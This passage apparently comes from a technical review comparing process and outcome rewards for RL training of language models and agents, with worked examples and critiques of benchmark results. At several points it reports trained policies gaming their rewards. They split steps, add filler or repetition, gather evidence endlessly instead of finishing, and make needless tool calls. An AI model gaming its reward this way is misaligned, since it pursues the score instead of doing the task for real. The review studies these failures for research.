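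Suppose the policy writes four responses to the ticket problem:

- **A:** "Five tickets cost 60 euros. The discount is 6 euros. The group pays 54 euros." This is right.
- **B:** "Five tickets cost 60 euros. The discount is 6 euros. The group pays 66 euros." This adds the discount instead of subtracting it.
- **C:** "Five tickets cost 60 euros. The discount is 10 euros. The group pays 50 euros." This gets the discount wrong.
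- **D:** "Each discounted ticket costs 10.80 euros, so the group pays 54 euros." This is right.

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives A and D an advantage of +1 and B and C an advantage of −1. The next table regroups the same numbers by shared text.

| Text | Found in | Average outcome | Step advantage | Total push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Five tickets cost 60 euros. The discount is" | A, B, C | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
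| "6 euros. The group pays" | A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| "54 euros" | A | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| "66 euros" | B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "10 euros. The group pays 50 euros" | C | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| All of D | D | 1 | +1 | +1 |

The step advantage is the average outcome minus the group mean, all divided by the standard deviation. The total push is the step advantage times the number of responses that contain the text. For the opening, that is 3 × (−1/3) = −1, which equals the sum of the original advantages of A, B and C. The wrong discount now has a lower advantage than the right one, although no one has scored either step.

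In general, let S be the set of responses that share a token and everything before it. The policy gives that token the same probability in all of them, so the gradient g of its log-probability is also the same, and

$$\sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}\, g \;=\; |S|\,\frac{\bar r_S - \bar r}{\sigma_r}\, g$$

Here r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the whole group, r̄_S is the mean reward in S, and |S| is the number of responses in S.

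The proof assumes that the loss weights every token in the group equally. Common training software does this, but the original version of GRPO first averaged over each response. The proof also assumes only one policy update per batch of responses, because with further updates, PPO-style clipping can treat a token differently in right and wrong responses. PRIME's main experiments made four updates per batch, so the equivalence would be exact only for the first update on each batch.

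The step rewards are useful only if responses share text. Sullivan and Koller checked this by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths problems. At least two responses shared an opening in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. This is a weak test, because two responses that share only their first word count as overlapping. The proportion of text in shared openings rose sharply as accuracy levelled off, so the hidden step rewards are most detailed when the policy has little left to learn. After a response diverges from all the others, every later token still gets the same credit.

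The identity describes precisely how comparing responses can locate an error and explains why process rewards have less to add when responses overlap, but it adds no new information to training. If locating errors were the main source of PRIME's gain, the gain should shrink in larger groups, where more responses share text. Cui and colleagues still found a lead of 4.4 points with 16 responses per prompt, which suggests that PRIME's reward does something else as well.

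### The flaw in GRPO's hidden rewards

The ticket example also shows the flaw that Sullivan and Koller found. The opening "Five tickets cost 60 euros" is correct, but two of the three responses that contain it fail, so GRPO makes it less likely. GRPO applies this penalty three times, once for each response that contains the opening, and the correct response A becomes less likely too. When a common opening does well, GRPO instead reinforces it once per response, and the policy may stop exploring alternatives.

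Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share the text up to that token. In the example, the total push on the opening shrinks from −1 to −1/3, while the push on the right answer in A stays at +1. This reduces the unwanted penalty but does not remove it, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

The gradient of the expected reward weights each token by how often the policy writes it. Counting a shared opening several times reflects that frequency, so it is not a mistake in itself. λ-GRPO gives up this property to put less weight on common openings, so experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

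In a toy task, the policy chose left or right four times. One path earned the highest reward, but its neighbours earned negative rewards, and all the other paths earned a safe 0.7. λ-GRPO found the best path more often than GRPO in all six versions of the task. In one version, λ-GRPO took that path 75 per cent of the time near the end of training, while GRPO never did. The researchers designed the task to trigger the flaw, so the results don't show how often it matters in practice.

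They then trained two small models on maths problems, with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Average of five maths benchmarks, per cent | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no penalty | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with penalty | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, no penalty | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
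| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with penalty | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO did better on 15 of the 20 individual scores. The largest gain, 7.4 points, is partly due to a bad baseline, since GRPO had left that model worse than before training. In the second row, most of the 3.5-point gain comes from three more AIME problems and two more AMC problems, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.2 points. These results make λ-GRPO worth testing on larger models, but they are too noisy to show that the hidden flaw costs ordinary training several points.

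### Partial credit in a very small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul report a much larger gain for process rewards in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, on the school word problems in GSM8K, using GRPO with five responses per prompt and varying only the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K, per cent |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 |
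| Outcome only | 53.8 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 |
| Process only | 63.7 |

Unlike PRIME's, the process reward here comes from a rule that compares the calculations in a response with those in a reference solution. The reward is the fraction of steps that match, with a penalty for responses that are too long. The policy gets one number for the whole response, so the method gives partial credit without assigning credit to individual steps. It has no reward model to keep up to date, but it needs a worked solution to every problem.

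Partial credit can still distinguish between responses to a problem when all of them reach a wrong answer, which is likely more common with such a weak model.

The training improved answers more than reasoning. Palandye and colleagues also examined responses to 45 problems, and judged 22 per cent of the process-only model's reasoning to be logically sound, compared with 40 per cent for the outcome-only model. The process-only responses also differed more in length from the reference solutions. Their abstract reports the opposite for both results. The process reward was supposed to raise the proportion of steps that matched the reference, but this was lower with process-only training (64 per cent) than with outcome-only training (77 per cent).

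The mixture with 90 per cent process reward produced the best reasoning, which was sound 60 per cent of the time, though 45 problems are too few to rank the methods reliably. Adding a little process reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while adding more raised it. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the process and outcome rewards conflicted. Variation between training runs could also explain the drop, but it is less likely to account for the full 10-point gap between process-only and outcome-only training.

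## Does tying step rewards to the correctness of the final answer work better?

Tying step rewards to the final answer removes some of the ways a policy can get rewarded for bad reasoning. Several methods that do this scored about 1 to 5 points higher than outcome-only training in their developers' experiments. However, much of that gain comes from small benchmarks, and some of the outcome-only runs scored well below what other groups got from the same models.

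### Paying for good steps only when the answer is right

The simplest link is a gate. *ReCode* (2025), a method for training models to write programs, pays the process reward only if the program passes its tests. *H²R* (2026) does the same for maths. If p is a response's process score, the reward is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\ p/4) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

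A response with a correct final answer gets a reward of at least 0.6, and one with a wrong answer gets 0, however good its steps look. This meets both of *Cliff*'s conditions, because a correct response always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, and making a wrong response longer doesn't increase its reward.

When *H²R* removed the gate, accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 45.65 to 39.13 per cent, and 34.2 per cent of the wrong responses had a process score of 3 or more. The accuracy figures suggest a test of only 46 problems, which would make the gap three problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a similar failure with rewards for desirable behaviours instead of PRM scores. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. Its remedy, like the gate in *H²R*, was to give the extra rewards only for right answers.

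When every response to a hard problem fails, the gate discards step scores that could have helped. Other designs therefore use step scores on wrong answers too.

### Multiplying the steps into a chance of success

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) is the method introduced in *Linking Process to Outcome*. Its reward model estimates h(t), the chance that step t puts the solution into a state from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that a solution of T steps ends correctly, and the reward for each step, are then

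$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big) \qquad\qquad r_t = \log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

The rewards therefore add up to log S(T). Training raises S(T) for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others. For wrong solutions, the reward model also learns from Monte Carlo step labels where the first fatal step occurred.

Suppose 1 − h is 0.95, 0.05 and 0.60 for the three lines of the wrong ticket solution. The estimated chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.03. The rewards are −0.05, −3.00 and −0.51. No reward can be positive, so adding filler can't raise the total. But CRM still credits each step with the sum of its own and all later rewards. The correct first line therefore gets −3.56, slightly worse than the −3.51 for the second line, which contains the mistake.

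Tying step rewards to the correctness of the final answer is not enough without step labels. In a test of choosing the best of 128 answers to MATH-500 problems, CRM reached 38.2 per cent accuracy without labels marking the first error, 47.6 per cent with a tenth of them and 56.6 per cent with all of them. A majority vote reached 44.8 per cent.

*Linking Process to Outcome* derives its reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential, and cites the guarantee that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. As with PRIME, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the final potential differs between right and wrong answers. When training uses no known answers, there is no original reward to preserve, and the policy maximises the learned score log S(T).

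S(t) also differs from the real chance of success partway through a solution because it starts at 1 for every problem, however hard, and can only fall. Stopping after a good first line should therefore earn a higher reward than attempting the rest, the same incentive that led PURE's policies to write "Thank you."

That did not happen in the reported run. Training stayed stable, and phrases such as "let's check" became more common. But when the researchers took the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, which also gives rewards that are never positive, the responses shrank and the policy hacked the reward. The formula alone can't explain CRM's stability, which probably comes from how its reward model learned its scores.

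### Whether CRM matched training on known answers

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems, with four responses per prompt. The table compares CRM with other rewards. PQM is a PRM trained to rank the steps of a solution. The last column also includes three small tests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

| Accuracy, per cent | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average of these three | Average of all six |
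|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without known answers** | | | | | |
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 46.8 | 36.9 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.8 | 36.6 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 47.8 | 42.2 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| **With known answers** | | | | | |
| Verifiable reward only | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 50.9 | 43.7 |
| PRIME | 81.2 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 50.5 | 44.5 |
| PURE | 82.4 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
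| CRM | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 55.2 | 49.7 |

Training on PQM led to repetition, as it did with the ordinary PRM. One response to an arithmetic sequence problem ended with "Let" on line after line. Both models' MATH-500 scores are close to the 71.8 per cent that *Stop Summation* reports for the untrained model.

CRM without known answers scored 4.8 points higher than the model trained only on the verifiable reward across all six benchmarks, but only 1.4 points higher on the three larger ones. It stood out most on AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems, compared with nine for the verifiable-only model. Adding the verifiable reward to CRM reduced the number solved to ten, so the 13 may be partly due to luck.

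The verifiable-only run was also somewhat weak, since PURE's developers and Gadetsky and colleagues both reached almost 53 per cent on the larger benchmarks with outcome-only training of the same base model. CRM's 52.4 per cent only matches those results. Matching them without checking answers during training is still useful, although CRM's reward model had already learned from labels based on known answers to other problems.

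Adding the verifiable reward raised CRM's average on the larger benchmarks by 2.8 points, but the two rewards are on very different scales. A right answer adds 1, while a single step with a value of 0.05 subtracts 3. One correct step wrongly given such a low value can therefore leave a right solution with less reward than a wrong one.

### Using the PRM only to find the first error

*Save the Good Prefix*, by Liu and colleagues, uses much less of a PRM's output in its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). VPPO uses the PRM only when the final answer is wrong, and then only to locate the first error, because researchers can test that ability on benchmarks such as ProcessBench. It is much harder to say whether a step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.8.

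They first checked whether wrong responses contain useful steps. In a sample of 3,000, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first error, and these steps made up 34 per cent of the average response. On AIME 2025, the policy failed eight problems in all 32 attempts but solved each at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This comparison favours the method, because the policy got another 32 attempts from each of these starting points, up to 1,024 per problem.

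VPPO gives each token the value

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and the token is in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with α at 0.5. It then averages these values over each response and subtracts the mean of those averages across the group. Suppose two of four responses are right, and the other two make their mistake in the second of three equally long lines. The response averages are 1, 1, 1/6 and 1/6, so their mean is 0.58. Every token in a right response gets +0.42. In a wrong response, the correct first line gets −0.08 and the rest gets −0.58.

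The correct line still gets a slight penalty here. If all four responses fail in the same way, the mean drops to 0.17, so the first line gets +0.33 and the rest gets −0.17. VPPO therefore rewards good openings mainly on hard problems, where outcome-only training would teach the model little or nothing. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues also set any negative advantage on the prefix to zero.

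VPPO provably needs far fewer samples than outcome-only training in an idealised case. Suppose a solution requires H choices between two options, and only one sequence is right. A random policy finds it once in 2^H attempts on average. Outcome-only training needs at least about 2^H/H samples, while VPPO needs about H because it can learn one choice at a time. The proof assumes that the PRM never misses an error and that the policy starts by choosing at random, so the real benefit should be much smaller.

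Liu and colleagues treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. On 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, this rule found the right step 63.2 per cent of the time. It flagged a step too early in 25.0 per cent of cases, flagged one too late in 7.3 per cent, and found no error in 4.5 per cent. Only a late flag rewards a mistake. An early flag penalizes some correct steps, but outcome-only training would penalize them too. If the PRM finds no error in a wrong response, the response gets no reward, so an empty pleasantry gains nothing from a high score.

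The policy still exploited the reward by splitting large steps into many small ones, which moved more of its text ahead of the first error. One response used 26 steps on a problem that needed four. Liu and colleagues reduced this splitting by giving no reward to the end of the correct prefix, for as many tokens as the prompt contains. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the change raised average accuracy from 34.4 to 35.4 per cent.

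The next table gives averages over eight maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. The second GRPO column is for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. VPPO also omits this step, so that column is the fairer comparison with VPPO.

| Average accuracy, per cent | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
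| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

VPPO gained 1.0 to 1.5 points over the better version of GRPO, and the PRM made each training step only about 10 per cent slower. On MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench together, the gain was at most half a point. The rest came from small sets of hard competition problems, where the method should help most but the results are also noisiest. On the 8-billion-parameter model, one competition accounts for more than three-quarters of the gain.

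VPPO also raised the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts by 2.5 to 6.6 points over GRPO. Clip and Delta had barely changed a similar measure. This is some evidence that rewarding good openings helps a policy solve new problems.

VPPO's gains depend on design choices that Liu and colleagues compared on the same benchmarks they used to report their results. With other ways of normalising the advantage, VPPO's average on the 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 34.8 to 38.0 per cent, and two of the four versions did worse than GRPO.

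### Shifting the step scores towards the outcome

Ding and colleagues keep all the step scores in Process Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), but move them up or down together according to the final answer. The advantage of token t is

$$A_t = \frac{r_t - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(R - \bar R\big)$$

Here r_t is the PRM's score for the segment that contains the token, R is the outcome reward, and R̄ is the group's mean outcome reward. R is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for long responses. The values 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. PRPO does not add up later segments' scores, so each PRM score affects only the credit for its own segment.

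If half the responses are right, the shift for a wrong response is −1. With PRM scores of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.60, the three lines of the wrong ticket solution get advantages of +0.56, −2.56 and −0.65. This singles out the mistake better than the minimum or CRM does. But the shift only weakens the effect of a bad PRM score and doesn't always cancel it. If the PRM wrongly scored every line at 0.95, all three would get +0.56 and training would reinforce the wrong solution.

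On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 64.4 per cent with PRPO and 61.2 with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.0 and 69.8. These gains are 16 and 11 problems out of 500, from one run each. Scoring the responses also raised the time per training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds.

A bigger concern is that the outcome-only baseline may have been weak. Gadetsky and colleagues trained the same two base models on outcome rewards alone, and the models scored 6 to 8 points higher than they did with PRPO. Ding and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens and penalized long ones heavily. By their formula, a response just over 1,024 tokens loses about 1 point of reward, and one at the limit loses 2, which is as much as the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer. PRPO may have helped mostly by making up for a poor outcome reward.

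PRPO was also fragile. It divides each response at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. When Ding and colleagues used equal segments instead, accuracy on the smaller model fell to 29.8 per cent, and to 2.4 per cent with random cuts. Replacing the fixed mean and standard deviation with values calculated from the sampled responses worked at first, but accuracy dropped almost to zero from the sixth pass through the data.

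### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal and colleagues name three obstacles to adding PRMs to GRPO:

1. An unreliable PRM can override a reliable check of the answer.
2. If step scores become a single number, one biased score can distort the reward for the whole response.
3. GRPO expects one reward per response, so developers have to convert step scores into a form it can use.

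The proposed method, VeriGate, addresses the first problem with a gate that leaves GRPO unchanged unless every response in the group fails. It addresses the other two by comparing sums of later step scores within the group.

The gate opens when every sampled response to a prompt fails, which is common. Before training, all of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's sampled responses failed on 45.6 per cent of MATH prompts and on 82.9 per cent of prompts in a harder set. After one pass of outcome-only training, the figures were still 39.9 and 78.2 per cent.

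Agrawal and colleagues also tested the gate by removing it and training on PRM scores alone. The table gives unweighted averages over six benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 24.8 per cent when trained with outcome-only GRPO.

| Average accuracy, per cent | PRM on every prompt, no verifiable reward | PRM only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0 | 26.7 |
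| VeriGate's sum of later scores | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The choice of credit rule made a difference of almost 12 points without the gate, but about one point with it. Limiting when the PRM could influence training therefore mattered more than how its scores were combined.

The paper reports average improvements of about 20 per cent for this model and 12 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative gains, so solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50 per cent improvement. In percentage points, the average gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. On the smaller model, most of the gain comes from AMC. Dr. GRPO, an outcome-only variant that corrects a bias in GRPO, averaged 26.6 per cent. It beat VeriGate on MATH-500, 44.4 to 41.6, and would have the higher average if AMC were excluded.

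### One wrong solution under every rule

The table shows each rule applied to the wrong ticket solution, with PRM scores of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.60, assuming that all the wrong responses in a group of four look alike. The rows for the sum, the minimum and CRM show returns before any baseline, so only their pattern can be compared with the other rows. The scores for the minimum range from −1 to 1, as in PURE. The VPPO row omits the cut at the end of the prefix because it would leave nothing to reward in such a short solution.

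| Credit for steps 1, 2 and 3 | Two of four responses right | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum | 1.60, 0.65, 0.60 | 1.60, 0.65, 0.60 |
| Minimum | −0.90, −0.90, 0 | −0.90, −0.90, 0 |
| CRM | −3.56, −3.51, −0.51 | −3.56, −3.51, −0.51 |
| VPPO | −0.08, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.33, −0.17, −0.17 |
| PRPO | +0.56, −2.56, −0.65 | +1.56, −1.56, +0.35 |
| VeriGate | −1, −1, −1 | +1.41, −0.65, −0.76 |

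Unlike the minimum and CRM, VPPO and PRPO separate the correct first line from the mistake within a single response. When all four responses fail, PRPO also encourages the last line, "60 − 10 = 50", because its arithmetic is right even though the answer is wrong. VPPO avoids this by penalising everything after the first error, but that would also penalise a policy for noticing its mistake and starting to correct it.

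### How PURE and PRIME did as baselines

Only two of these papers tested PURE, and only *Linking Process to Outcome* tested PRIME. In that paper, PURE with known answers scored 54.6 per cent on the three larger benchmarks, 0.6 points behind CRM with known answers. PRIME scored 50.5 per cent, slightly below the verifiable reward alone, because it did poorly on Minerva Math. It beat the verifiable reward by 5.0 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 points on OlympiadBench.

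Without known answers, PURE scored 47.8 per cent on these benchmarks. PURE's developers and Gadetsky and colleagues had each reached 54 to 55 per cent with the same base model. PURE's results depend heavily on the PRM, but *Linking Process to Outcome* doesn't say which one it used for this baseline. It also describes no separate tuning for PURE or PRIME. CRM's 4.6-point lead over PURE without known answers may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

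Ding and colleagues report that PURE scored 64.2 per cent on MATH-500 with the smaller model and 71.4 per cent with the larger, one and three problems behind PRPO. When they gave the larger model many attempts at each problem, PURE averaged slightly higher than PRPO on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 and slightly lower on AIME 2025. They made some effort to treat PURE fairly, keeping its original reward settings and leaving out the length penalty. But Gadetsky and colleagues scored about 10 points higher using PURE's code with their own unsupervised PRM.

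Liu and colleagues cite PURE and PRIME but tested neither. They chose baselines that use a fixed PRM, although PURE also uses one. One of these baselines was meant to give wrong responses partial credit for their correct steps. With the paper's formula and settings, that credit cannot exceed 0.00005, so the method differs noticeably from GRPO only when every response fails. Agrawal and colleagues did not test PURE or PRIME either, so neither VPPO nor VeriGate has been compared directly with them.

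## Do the remedies hold for agents that act over many turns?

Some do. Retraining the reward model alongside the policy, as PRIME does, also worked for a shopping agent and a puzzle-playing agent, which scored 5 to 9 points higher than agents trained by the same algorithm on outcomes alone. But when a fixed judge scored every turn of a video-editing agent, the agent learned to gather evidence until it ran out of turns, and it did worse than an agent trained only on outcomes on three of four kinds of task. Phasing out the judge's reward partway through training recovered most of the lost performance and produced a large gain on the longest kind of task.

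### What changes when a step is an action

In each turn, an agent's policy writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a command. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation, such as a page of results. The turn is a natural unit to score, so DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to define doesn't apply. The policy can't change where a turn ends by adding line breaks, although it can take more turns.

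The reward usually comes only at the end, and it may reflect partial success, as when a shopping agent buys the right kettle in the wrong colour. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a system for training agents, adds step scores on the grounds that outcome rewards leave most turns unsupervised. GRPO does train every turn, but it gives them all the same credit, however many there are.

Outcomes also depend on luck in the environment. An implicit process reward is the log-ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the same action, so it can credit only the agent's choices. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that treating this log-ratio as a reward assumes that each action has a predictable result. Otherwise, extra terms remain that reflect how much better or worse the next state was than expected. If a negotiating partner happens to be generous, the reward model can account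 for the success only by raising the scores of whatever the agent said.

### How iStar scores actions

iStar, the method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, came out in September 2025. Like PRIME, it keeps training an implicit reward model on the policy's newest attempts. It differs in scoring whole actions instead of tokens and in learning from ranked pairs of episodes. The reward for action a_t, taken after history h_t, is

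$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where π_old is the version of the policy that produced the episode. Let r_φ(τ) be the sum of these rewards over an episode τ. For a better episode τ⁺ and a worse one τ⁻ on the same task, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau^+) - r_\phi(\tau^-)\big)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss applied to episodes. As with other implicit reward models, it constrains only the totals.

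iStar then computes two advantages. The episode advantage is ordinary GRPO on the outcome reward r_o. The step advantage compares each action's reward with those of all actions in the group of episodes:

$$A(a_t) = \frac{r_o(\tau) - \text{mean}(r_o)}{\text{std}(r_o)} + \alpha\,\frac{r_\phi(a_t) - \text{mean}(r_\phi)}{\text{std}(r_\phi)}$$

The experiments set α to 1. Suppose a group has one successful and one failed shopping episode, each with three actions:

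| | Search | Open a product | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episode, step reward | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Successful episode, combined advantage | +1.96 | +1.32 | +1.64 |
| Failed episode, step reward | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Failed episode, combined advantage | −0.36 | −2.93 | −1.64 |

Outcome-only GRPO would give −1 to all three actions in the failed episode. iStar puts most of the blame on opening the wrong product and little on the sensible search. It doesn't add up later rewards, so extra actions can't raise the credit of earlier ones.

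A drawback of normalisation is that dividing step rewards by their standard deviation makes even tiny differences between them count about as much as the outcome. If every episode in a group fails, the episode advantage is zero and the step rewards alone determine the update.

### What iStar gained

iStar's developers tested it in three environments. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop with over a million products and buys one that fits an instruction. In VisualSokoban, it sees a picture of a small room and pushes boxes onto targets. In SOTOPIA, it pursues a social goal in conversation with another language model. The table gives averages over three training runs on the first two, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. GiGPO is a method that compares actions taken from identical states.

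| Per cent | WebShop success | WebShop score | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 89.3 ± 2.8 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| Outcome-only RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 87.6 ± 4.7 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | 91.3 ± 0.6 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 91.2 ± 1.5 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 93.6 ± 1.0 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

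Both of PRIME's results come from WebShop. It completed 81.5 per cent of the tasks and had a score of 91.3, which includes partial credit for products that meet some of the requirements. iStar beat PRIME by 5.0 points in success rate and 2.3 in score. PRIME's success rate was 4.1 points higher than RLOO's but only 1.4 points higher than GRPO's.

Scoring whole actions seems to explain much of iStar's lead. When the developers switched iStar to token-level rewards, its WebShop success fell from 89.1 to 82.0 per cent, close to PRIME's result. In another test, success was 81.3 per cent when they added the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages. They ran each version only once, so gaps of a few points could be chance.

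These figures are each run's best validation score, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The outcome-only baselines don't look weak, however. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop with GRPO and reached only 68.5 per cent, though with 150 training steps instead of 200. The two groups' GRPO results differ by more than iStar's lead over GRPO.

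On SOTOPIA's ten-point scale, the score rose from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 when the model talked to itself, a gain of about 2 per cent, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o, a gain of about 7 per cent. The paper reports these gains as 14 and 48 per cent.

### Can PRIME handle graded outcomes?

iStar's developers left PRIME out of VisualSokoban and SOTOPIA because, they say, its cross-entropy loss works only with binary outcomes. A ranking loss only needs to know which episode was better.

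The cross-entropy loss also accepts labels between 0 and 1. It is lowest when σ(r_φ(τ)) equals the label, so an outcome of 0.7 pulls the predicted value towards 0.7. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used graded labels in this way for tutoring, document writing and medical advice. iStar instead reduces graded outcomes to two classes, counting a SOTOPIA episode as positive if its score is above 6. The same threshold would have given PRIME the two-class labels it needed.

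Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that scoring whole turns worked better than scoring tokens. In a tutoring example, the token rewards for the same words kept fluctuating as the reward model trained, but their sum over each turn ranked the turns consistently after about 20 updates. One version of their method uses these sums only to divide up the outcome reward:

$$\tilde r_k = R \cdot \frac{\exp(r_k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\eta)}$$

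Here R is the outcome, r_k is the implicit reward for turn k, and η controls how evenly R is divided among the turns. The turn rewards always add up to R, so the agent can't increase its total by prolonging the conversation. If the agent fails completely, every turn's reward is zero. In the reported experiments, a language model played the user, and turn-level rewards beat outcome-only training, PRIME's token rewards and a language-model judge on all three tasks.

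### An agent that never finished

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, from October 2026, tested a judge that stayed fixed during training. Zhao, Cao and Hu trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks for training and 81 tasks from other films for testing. There were four kinds of task:

- **Content Selection:** choose the shots that fit a description.
- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shots in order.
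- **Rough Cut:** decide where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** add dialogue, music and transitions, then render the result.

Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn as +1, 0 or −1, and the process reward was the average of three such judgements. Training compared this reward with the rewards other episodes earned at the same turn number:

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

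One run kept the weight λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30 and then trained on outcomes alone. The weight fell along a cubic curve, so it was already 0.06 at update 25.

| | Untrained | Outcome-only GRPO | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
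| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All 81 tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Turns per episode | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Episodes stopped by a budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The 0.46 figure can be calculated from the overall average and the other three scores. With the fixed weight, the agent did worse than outcome-only GRPO on everything except Fine Cut. On Content Selection, it did no better than an agent that selected every shot, which would score 0.478.

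After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent made more than three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent and often scored zero because it reached its limit before delivering a result.

The cause differs from that of the filler steps in mathematics, because each turn is credited only with its own score. The judge gave +1 for new, relevant information, 0 for routine file operations, and no credit for a valid answer file in itself. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight episodes gather more evidence and score +1, while the eighth writes its answer and scores 0. With λ at 0.5, the process reward gives the finishing turn an advantage of about −1.2 and the other seven about +0.2. The penalty for finishing is large enough to cancel a typical outcome advantage.

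*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, in general, maximising process reward is safe only if every action that is worse for the outcome also earns less total process reward than the best action. A score based only on the latest observation can violate this condition because it may not account for what the agent already knows.

The same behaviour can occur without a learned judge. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent received a reward for making the tool calls in a reference solution but no penalty for extra ones. It made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and 97 per cent of its episodes ended without an answer. Penalising unnecessary calls fixed both problems.

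*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a judge that looks for repeated attempts at a repair. An agent could satisfy it by running the same test command over and over. The paper adds automatic checks that can only subtract reward, so the agent can't earn reward from them, as with Clip's capped scores.

### What reducing the weight achieved

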